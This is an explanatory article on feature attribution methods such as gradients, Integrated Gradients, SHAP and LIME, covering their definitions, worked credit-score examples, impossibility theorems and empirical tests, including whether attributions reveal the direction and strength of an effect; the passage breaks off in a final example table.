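# Whether feature attribution methods can reveal influence and evidential strength in model decisions

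## What do feature attribution methods compute?

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine learning model. Given a model and one case, such as a loan application, a method assigns each input, or feature, a number called its attribution, which represents that feature's share in the output. A feature might be an applicant's income, a stock's recent return, or a single pixel of a scan. For images, software usually displays the attributions as colours over the picture, producing a saliency map.

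A model, in this setting, is just a function. It takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and returns a number $f(x)$, which may be a score, a probability or a forecast. Consider a lender that scores loan applicants by the rule

score = 2 × income − 30 × debt ratio,

with income in tens of thousands of dollars a year and the debt ratio as the share of income that goes on debt payments. Nobody needs a special method to explain this model. An extra unit of income adds 2 points, and a debt ratio higher by 0.1 costs 3.

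Most models in use are much harder to read. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that tree ensembles (many decision trees added together) and deep neural networks carry out so many operations that their parameters no longer show what each feature does. Lenders and other users still have to account for the results. Chen and colleagues cite the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the notices that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give applicants they turn down.

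Developers also have reason to ask which features drove a prediction, because a classifier can score well on held-out data by relying on quirks of its dataset. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But the words that drove one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

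### Gradients, baselines and Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient of $f$ at $x$, which is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. For the credit score, the gradient is 2 for income and −30 for the debt ratio for every applicant. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, but *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats it as the natural counterpart of a linear model's coefficients.

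They also noticed that the gradient can miss a feature's effect. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 had the feature been 0. The input used for this kind of comparison is called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that whenever people assign blame, they also compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For a network that recognises objects, they suggest a black image as the baseline. Other common choices are all zeros, the average case, or a set of background cases drawn from the training data.

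Let the baseline for the credit score be the average applicant, with an income of 5 and a debt ratio of 0.4, who scores 10 − 12 = −2. The applicant whose score we want to explain has an income of 4 and a debt ratio of 0.2, and scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the difference to account for is 4 points.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, accounts for them by walking in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adding up each feature's slope along the way:

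$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ along the line between them, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, which Sundararajan and colleagues report takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. The credit score's slopes are constant, so income gets 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, and the debt ratio gets −30 × (0.2 − 0.4) = +6.

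| Feature | Applicant | Average | Gradient | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 4 | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Debt ratio | 0.2 | 0.4 | −30 | +6 |
| Score | 2 | −2 | | sum: +4 |

The attributions depend on the baseline as well as the applicant. With a baseline of zero income and zero debt, the same formula gives +8 for income and −6 for the debt ratio. Both pairs of attributions are correct, because a debt ratio of 0.2 is better than the average applicant's but worse than having no debt. Chen and colleagues give a starker example in their 2022 survey, with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. Against an all-zeros baseline, the attribution for being male is 0 if the programmer coded male as 0 and −10 if the programmer coded it as 1, even though the two models are equivalent. With the average as the baseline, the coding makes no difference.

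### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint payoff. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. Write $v(S)$ for the profit when the group $S$ comes to work. Employee $i$'s marginal contribution to that group is $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the extra profit when $i$ joins. This extra may be large if the office is empty and small if it is full, so the Shapley value takes a weighted average over all the groups that $i$ could join:

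$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ employees. If the employees arrive in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are already there when $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is therefore $i$'s average contribution over all orders of arrival.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this idea. Features replace the employees, and $v(S)$ becomes the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The credit example has two possible orders. If income comes first, the score goes from −2 to −4, and the debt ratio then raises it to 2. If the debt ratio comes first, the score goes from −2 to 4, and income then lowers it to 2. Income contributes −2 and the debt ratio +6 in both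 orders, so these are also their averages, and they match the Integrated Gradients values.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions when the model is not linear. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that returns the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, the first feature is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley calculation instead switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, and the output stays at 0 until both have changed. The second feature to change therefore gets full credit, and averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

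An exact Shapley calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets of features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software avoids this by sampling feature orders at random or by using the structure of particular models. For tree ensembles, an algorithm computes the exact values quickly.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

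A credit model needs a number for every feature, so it can't be run with income simply left out. Computing a Shapley value therefore requires choosing what values to use for the missing features, and there are two main ways to do this.

The marginal answer fills the gaps with values from background cases, whatever the known features happen to be, and averages the resulting outputs. The conditional answer averages only over cases that share the known features. In symbols, with $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$ and $X$ for a randomly drawn case,

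$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Sarpong and Commey note that the conditional and marginal versions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, because conditional averages are hard to estimate. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) report in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the most common SHAP software also uses the marginal version, so an unqualified "SHAP" usually refers to the marginal version.

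The choice between the marginal and conditional versions can change the attributions considerably. In the credit score example, the attributions of −2 and +6 are the marginal ones. Suppose that people with lower incomes tend to have heavier debts: those who earn 4 have an average debt ratio of 0.5, and those with a debt ratio of 0.2 earn 6 on average. Under the conditional version, learning only the applicant's income moves the expected score from −2 to 8 − 15 = −7, because a low income now also implies a higher expected debt ratio. Learning only the debt ratio moves it from −2 to 12 − 6 = 6. Averaging over the two orders gives −4.5 for income and +8.5 for the debt ratio. The total is still 4 and the lender's formula is unchanged, but the attributions now also reflect how income and debt are related among applicants.

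The conditional version can credit a feature that the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model's inputs included age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal SHAP gave BMI an attribution of zero, while conditional SHAP gave it a nonzero attribution because BMI is correlated with features the model uses.

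They argue that neither version is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user cares about the model or about the world behind the data. With a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set them to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, as expected, since changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't affect the prediction. With cancer data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a single gene out of a correlated group. In this case, the conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes. By contrast, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, are among those who endorse the marginal version outright.

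### LIME's local linear fit

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, does not decompose the output directly. It fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original near one input, and reads the attributions off the surrogate's coefficients. The procedure starts by describing the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. LIME then makes many altered copies in which some parts are missing, runs the original model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies that stay close to the original. Formally it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

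$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of present and absent parts, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from the input $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use the penalty to cap the number of parts with nonzero coefficients, so that a person can take in the whole explanation.

For the credit score, if we replace each "absent" feature with the average applicant's value and leave out the penalty, the altered copies score −2, −4, 4 and 2. A linear model with an intercept of −2 and coefficients of −2 and +6 fits all four scores exactly. If we instead fit the model to the raw values of income and debt ratio, the coefficients are 2 and −30. So a "LIME coefficient" can resemble either an attribution or a slope, depending on how the user set up the features.

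Lundberg and Lee showed that this agreement with SHAP holds in general when the fit uses one particular choice of weights and no penalty. The fit then returns exactly the Shapley values. LIME's own weights are chosen heuristically and do not guarantee this.

### Completeness and linearity

Two properties come up constantly in arguments about these methods. Completeness is the requirement that the attributions add up to the gap between the output and the baseline output:

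$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

In the credit example, the attributions −2 and 6 sum to 4, the difference between the output of 2 and the baseline output of −2. When the baseline is a set of background cases, their average output replaces $f(x')$. For a linear score this equals the output of the average case, but for most other models the two differ. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete, but the plain gradient is not, because its values of 2 and −30 do not sum to the difference in output. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when people use the output as a quantity, as with a model that sets insurance premiums.

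Linearity means that if a lender's score is $a$ times one model plus $b$ times another, its attributions should be $a$ times those for the first model plus $b$ times those for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues use a narrower condition, which applies when a model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each. Each feature's attribution should then be what it would get from its own function alone. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

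Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved that if a method is complete and linear and gives zero to features the model ignores, then on a linear model it must give each feature its slope times its distance from the baseline. This is why SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed on the credit score. The result does not apply to conditional SHAP, which can credit ignored features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also showed that attributions stay close to this formula for smooth models that curve only slightly, provided that small changes in the model do not change the attributions too much.

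Uniqueness theorems are a major argument for both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once we define what it means for a feature to be absent, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that match the model's output, give zero to missing features, and never decrease for a feature when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Janzing and colleagues restate a similar theorem for Integrated Gradients. Among methods that add up slopes along a single path from baseline to input, it is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike.

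### Five things a reader may want to know

Someone who sees "debt ratio: +6" may want any of several different facts from it. At least five are worth keeping apart.

- Whether the feature affected the output. This is a question about influence, meaning how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed.
- In which direction it works, so whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output.
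- Which partners it has. In an interaction, the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, as when a high income helps only applicants with few debts.
- Under which conditions the effect holds. A trading model may respond to a recent price rise one way in calm markets and the opposite way in a crash. Each such set of conditions is a regime.
- How strongly the feature counts as evidence, for instance that the applicant will repay. One measure of this is the weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

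The first four can be read directly from the credit score's formula. Both features have influence. Income raises the score and the debt ratio lowers it. Neither effect depends on the other feature, and both are the same for every applicant. The attributions have the opposite signs to these effects, −2 for income and +6 for the debt ratio, because this applicant earns less than average and owes less than average. A reader who knows the baseline can still recover the slope for income by dividing its attribution by its difference from the baseline: −2 / (4 − 5) = 2. This works because the model is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for richer models, complete and linear attributions do not in general reveal the direction of a feature's effect.

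The formula does not contain the fifth fact. The six points are units of score, and what they imply about repayment depends on who has repaid in the past. Still, attributions are commonly described as evidence. For example, the reference page for one of the SHAP software's plots describes the values as the evidence that moves the output from a "prior expectation" to the final prediction.

All five also differ from the effects of a real change in the applicant's life. An applicant who gets a raise may use it to pay off a loan, which changes both income and debt ratio. Measuring influence in the sense used here means changing only the income figure given to the model and keeping the debt ratio fixed. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attributions with causal effects in the world as a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings.

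### The common plots

Most people see feature attributions as plots, and four kinds are standard in the SHAP software. Its documentation illustrates them with a tree ensemble that uses US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s.

A waterfall plot explains one case. The horizontal axis is the model's output, and each row is a feature. The plot starts at the bottom from the average output over the background cases. Each row then moves the total to the right with a red bar or to the left with a blue one, and the top row ends at the output for this case. The longest bars are at the top. For the credit applicant, the plot would start at −2, move left to −4 for income, and move right to 2 for the debt ratio. According to the page for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, the software by default explains this kind of classifier in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability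 of "yes" divided by the probability of "no"), so a bar of length 1 does not represent a fixed number of percentage points.

The bar chart summarises many cases. Each feature has one bar, whose length is the average absolute value of that feature's attributions, so positive and negative attributions don't cancel. For example, a second applicant with an income of 6 and a debt ratio of 0.6 has attributions of +2 and −6. Across the two applicants, each feature's signed attributions average zero, but the bars have lengths 2 and 6. The software also draws a bar chart for a SHAP explanation of a single case, where the bars show that case's attributions.

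A beeswarm plot shows the individual cases that the bar chart averages. Each feature has a row, with a dot for every case. The horizontal position of the dot is the attribution, its colour is the value of the feature, and dots pile up where many cases have similar attributions. In a beeswarm plot of the credit score, high debt ratios would be on the left of their row and low ones on the right. By default, the rows are ordered by average absolute attribution, as in the bar chart. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* page notes that this order favours broad effects over rare but large ones. In the census example, age comes first by the average, but capital gains (profits from selling assets) have the largest attribution for any single person.

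The dependence plot, which the software calls a scatter plot, shows one feature at a time. The horizontal axis is the feature's value and the vertical axis is its attribution, with one dot per case. For income in the credit score, the dots would lie on a straight line with slope 2 that crosses zero at the average income of 5. For age in the census example, the dots form a cloud, and two people of the same age can have quite different attributions. The page for SHAP's *scatter plot* describes this vertical spread as a sign of interaction and suggests colouring the dots by a second feature to look for the one that interacts with the first. Colouring by education shows that well-educated 20-year-olds have lower attributions for age than less educated ones.

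A dependence plot can also show whether a puzzling bar in a waterfall plot is part of a general pattern. One person in the census data had a capital gain of $2,174, and the waterfall plot has a large negative bar for it, which would suggest that making money on investments is a sign of low income. In the dependence plot, small capital gains generally have lower attributions than no capital gains. The documentation doesn't explain why, but suggests examining the data more closely and training the model more carefully.

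## Does an attribution show whether, and in which direction, a feature moves the output?

A credit applicant's debt ratio can have an attribution of +6 even though a higher debt ratio lowers the score. The attribution is positive only because this applicant's debt ratio is below average, so its sign doesn't show how more debt would change the score.

A feature can have an attribution of zero and still affect the output. Someone who earns the average income of 5 gets an attribution of 0 for income, although each extra unit of income would add 2 points. Janzing and colleagues defend this behaviour in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In their view, SHAP is meant to explain why an output differs from the average output, and a feature at its own average does not help explain that difference.

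Dividing an attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the slope of a linear model, but this stops working once the model curves. Take a model with one feature, $f(x) = x^2 - x$, and explain its output at $x = 1$. Suppose that in the background cases $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.6. With a single feature, completeness leaves no choice about the attribution, which has to be the whole difference between the output and the average output:

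$$\phi = f(1) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = 0 - (0.6 - 0) = -0.6$$

The slope of the model is $2x - 1$, which equals +1 at $x = 1$, so raising the feature a little raises the output. Yet the attribution is negative, and dividing it by the feature's distance of 1 from the mean gives an estimated slope of −0.6. Changing the baseline changes the attribution but not the model or its slope at $x = 1$. The attribution is 0 against a single baseline of 0 and +0.25 against a baseline of 0.5.

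### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of mismatch is possible for every complete and linear attribution method, including marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients, as long as the model could have come from a moderately rich class. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose the reader wants to know what a slightly higher income would do to an applicant's score. The null hypothesis is that the score rises with income in some window around the applicant's current income, and the alternative is that it falls. The reader applies a rule that turns this one applicant's attributions into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule can be anything, such as checking the attribution's sign, comparing it with a threshold, or dividing it by the distance from the baseline.

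Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the reader rejects it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues define both as worst cases. A rule's specificity is its lowest success rate over all the models in the class that fit the null hypothesis, and its sensitivity is its lowest success rate over all those that fit the alternative. A reader who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing. Their theorem is that every rule based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

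$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so none of them has a better guarantee than a coin.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline puts some probability outside the window. If the baseline is the training data, a single training example outside the window is enough to meet the second condition. The theorem also assumes that the class of models includes models that behave in either of the two ways inside the window and are piecewise linear outside it. Modestly sized neural networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, can represent such functions.

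The proof constructs two models that behave differently inside the window but receive the same attribution. The credit score can illustrate this. The baseline is still the average applicant, with an income of 5, and the window covers incomes between 3.5 and 4.5, around the applicant's income of 4. Lender A uses the original rule of 2 points per unit of income. Lender B also gives 8 points for an income of 4, but its score falls by 2 points per unit of income within the window and rises by 6 points per unit above 4.5. Lender C gives a flat 8 points within the window and adds 4 points per unit above it. All three still subtract 30 times the debt ratio.

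| Lender | Points at income 4 | Points at 4.5 | Points at 5 | Effect of a small raise | Attribution of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score rises | −2 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 10 | Score falls | −2 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 10 | None | −2 |

With every lender, the applicant scores 2, the average applicant scores −2, and the attributions are −2 for income and +6 for the debt ratio. The applicant can't tell from these numbers which lender made the decision, and so can't tell whether a small raise would help, hurt or do nothing.

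The general proof follows the same steps. Linearity lets Bilodeau and colleagues consider one feature's function by itself. By completeness, the attribution is the value of that function at the input minus its average over the baseline. They first choose the function's behaviour inside the window, then tilt the straight line outside it until the average gives the attribution they want. Models that are identical throughout the window can therefore have any attributions. If Lender A's rule turned downwards after 4.5 and came back to 8 points at an income of 5, the attribution of income would be 0, but a small raise from 4 would still earn points.

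In a cancer-trial study cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem shows that this inference isn't safe unless we know more about the model.

The theorem shows that no rule for reading the attributions works for every model in a rich class. It does not show that SHAP gives the wrong direction half the time for a particular model. A rule can work for linear models and, by Taimeskhanov and Garreau's result, can work approximately for smooth models that curve only slightly.

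The theorem also restricts the reader to the attributions for one case. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the marginal SHAP attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

The average on the right is the same for every applicant, so a dependence plot of many applicants traces the feature's own function, shifted up or down by a constant. For Lender B, the plot would dip between incomes of 3.5 and 4.5 if enough applicants have incomes in that range. The plot for $x^2 - x$ would have a slope of +1 at $x = 1$, even though the attribution there is −0.6. A plot of many cases can therefore show the direction of an effect when no single attribution does, although this simple reading fails when features interact.

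### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in a simple class of one-feature models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. If the background average of $x^n$ lies between ½ and 1, a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models.

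The slope of $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$ is $na - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds $1/n$. If $m$ is the background average of $x^n$, the attribution is $a(1 - m) - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds $1/(1 - m)$. Every model with $a$ between these two thresholds rises at $x = 1$ but gets a negative attribution. The first threshold is at most ½ and the second is at least 2, so this range always includes the interval from ½ to 2, which contains about 29% of draws from a standard normal distribution. The example $x^2 - x$ is one such model, with $a = 1$, $n = 2$ and $m = 0.6$.

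This calculation assumes that the background average of $x$ is 0, a condition missing from the statement of the result. With $n = 2$ and $m = 0.6$, SHAP gives the wrong sign for 30% of models under this assumption. If the average is 0.7 instead, the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, and SHAP gives the wrong sign for only about 8%. The 25% figure shows that wrong signs can be common among models as simple as a quadratic, but because the rate depends on the background average, it is not an error rate to expect from SHAP in general.

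### Where the plain gradient does better

The plain gradient has no baseline, which helps with questions about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, if the window is small enough, a test based on the gradient always correctly distinguishes an output that stays nearly constant in the window from one that varies by more than a set amount. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do no better than guessing on the same question, however small the window is, because the model's behavior near the baseline still affects them.

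The window must be smaller where the model bends more sharply. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe a function that looks like a straight line from a distance but has tiny, steep ripples. Its gradient at any point depends on the ripple there, not on the overall trend. A gradient that holds only over the next few cents of income doesn't help a borrower who can raise hers by $5,000.

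Günther and colleagues use this sort of example in a broader theory of when an explanation is informative. They start with all the functions the model might be and keep those that give the same prediction for the case at hand. From these, they keep those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last set is less complex than the one before it, where a set's complexity is how well its functions can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but become informative when the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones.

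This test is more demanding than the one Bilodeau and colleagues use, because it counts an explanation as informative only if it narrows down what the model does on other cases. A gradient can give the exact slope at one point and still fail. But both results suggest that an explanation needs to be combined with outside knowledge that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such facts about a model, or vouch that an explanation holds for all cases close to the one explained.

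Counterfactual explanations, which give a nearby input that would get a different decision, also require this knowledge. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that they too are uninformative about continuous models unless they come with a guarantee of stability.

Many gradient methods also average or perturb the input, so the user has another setting to choose. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that the level of perturbation can affect the sign of the result. A negative value therefore does not necessarily mean that the feature lowers the output, although saliency maps commonly present it that way.

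### Tests on trained models

Ordinary training might produce models that are easier to interpret than the theorem suggests, because engineers don't design networks to fool attribution methods. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age. The other three were standard image collections of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects.

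For each network, they picked 20 test examples and found the true behaviour by running the network on altered copies. In each copy, they moved one feature up or down by at most 10% of its range and left the others alone. To test direction, they asked whether the output was higher on average after raising the feature than after lowering it. To test influence, they asked whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison sample. They then tried 40 thresholds on the attributions to see how well any of them could separate yes from no on each question.

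SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for a slope to describe them well.

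The direction test penalized SHAP more than necessary because it counted a large positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its baseline. The same test would do badly on the linear credit score, where someone with low debts gets a positive attribution for the debt ratio even though raising the ratio lowers the score. The missing correction for the baseline may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign of the attribution would always match the slope. Some of the failure on direction could therefore come from how the attributions were interpreted. But SHAP also did poorly on the influence test, which is less open to this objection because it used only the size of the attribution.

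Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar split between size and direction inside a language model. They used GPT-2 Small, an early model, and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the activity of one layer into thousands of separate features. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and computed attributions for the probe's output. Then they increased the features one at a time in GPT-2 and measured how far each change shifted the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

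Across 116 features, the size of the average SHAP attribution had a rank correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the measured effect for a linear probe, and 0.28 for a small neural network probe. For direction, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16 respectively, and neither was statistically significant. The linear probe's raw weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

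Averaging probably explains part of this. For a linear probe, a SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its background average. Over many sentences these distances nearly cancel, so the average attribution is close to zero whether the weight is positive or negative. Attributions for individual sentences tracked direction better than the averages did, but the correlations were still only 0.14 and 0.09 among the features active in a sentence.

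SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, far more than they agreed with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. However, the attributions explained the probe while the interventions measured effects in GPT-2, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between those two models.

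Ranking features by average absolute attribution, as the standard bar chart does, discards the sign. *φ-Table* (2025) reports simulations with a known true response in which some highly ranked features, such as proxies for other features, had no clear direction in a linear model fitted to the same outputs. Sometimes a feature has no single direction. If the output is $x^2$, raising $x$ lowers the output when $x$ is negative and raises it when $x$ is positive.

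### Attributions as advice on what to change

Someone who gets an unwelcome decision may treat the attributions as instructions, increasing the features with positive numbers and reducing those with negative ones. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) examine when a method can support this use. They suppose that a person can change their features by at most a distance $\delta$ and has a goal, such as raising the output by at least $\tau$. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some allowed change would achieve the goal, an allowed change in the direction of the attributions would too. The length of that change doesn't have to match the size of the attributions.

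Many researchers also want explanations to be robust, so that two nearly identical people don't get very different advice. Fokkema and colleagues define robustness as attributions changing continuously with the input. They prove that for any nontrivial goal of this kind, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both robust and recourse sensitive. Unlike the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, this result covers methods that are neither complete nor linear.

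The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows why a continuous attribution can't always indicate which way to move a feature. If people can move by 1 and want to raise the output by 0.5, anyone above 0.25 has to move right and anyone below −0.25 has to move left. Between those points, either direction works. To indicate the right direction, the attribution must be positive above 0.25 and negative below −0.25, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. There it gives no direction, although either would work. SmoothGrad, for instance, gives $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$.

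Integrated Gradients can point people in the wrong direction even when only one direction is right. Fokkema and colleagues use $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, which peaks at 0, and consider people who want to lower their output. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at the peak. A person at $x = 2$ would lower the output by moving right, but if they take the negative sign as a reason to move left to 1, the output rises from about 0.02 to 0.37.

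They also tested a case inspired by van Erven's trouble getting a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. Their invented photo checker squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background, and rejects the photo if the result is too small. For one rejected photo, all the saliency maps were flat. The gradient methods and one version of LIME gave every pixel zero, another version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value, and SHAP gave slightly negative values that were almost invisible. None of the maps showed that darkening the background would get the photo accepted.

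The conflict disappears when the acceptable inputs form a convex region, as they do for a linear classifier. In a convex region, a straight line between any two points stays inside the region, so each person has a single nearest acceptable input, which moves smoothly as the person's features change. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse ahead of robustness. They also suggest giving people the set of all directions that work, since this set doesn't have to change abruptly where a single recommended direction would.

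### Credit for features the model never uses

Conditional SHAP can also credit a feature that the model never uses, as it did with BMI in the health survey. Janzing and colleagues show this with two binary features and the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each value occurs half the time, so the average output is ½. For the input (1, 1), learning only that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because it reveals that $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1$ is already known, learning $x_2$ adds nothing. Conditional SHAP averages these two contributions, ½ and 0, and gives $x_2$ an attribution of ¼, while marginal SHAP gives it 0.

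They make a causal argument for the marginal version. Someone can change the income typed into the model and leave every other typed number alone, however income and debts are related in real life. This intervention breaks the link between the changed inputs and the rest, which keep their usual distribution, so the resulting average is exactly the marginal one. The argument requires no causal knowledge about the outside world, because the inputs clearly cause the output.

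Some researchers want attributions to give credit to features the model doesn't use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over this "indirect influence". On one view, a feature has influence if the model's other inputs carry information about it, and conditional attributions are useful because they detect this. An auditor might care that a lender's decisions follow applicants' ethnicity through their postcodes, even if the lender never recorded ethnicity. Indirect influence is reasonable to look for, but finding it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the input.

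The drawback of conditional attributions is that they need a model of how the features are related. Marginal attributions require running the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a very low income with enormous loan payments, where its output may mean little. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead uses assumptions about which features cause which others, and separates a feature's direct effect from the effect it has by changing other features.

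If the exact value of the marginal version isn't zero, the model must respond to the feature for some combination of values taken from the case and the background. Knowing this may not help an applicant much. For Lender C, income has an attribution of −2, yet a small raise changes nothing.

Correlated features can also make attributions change when developers retrain a model, because one version may rely on a feature and the next on its near-copy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that such disagreement between feature rankings is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning that one closely follows another. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is a separate result about a single fixed model.

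### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors have built models in which SHAP assigns zero to the one feature that determines the output and a nonzero value to a feature that has no effect on it. The smallest, in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), has two binary features, with all four combinations equally likely.

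| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

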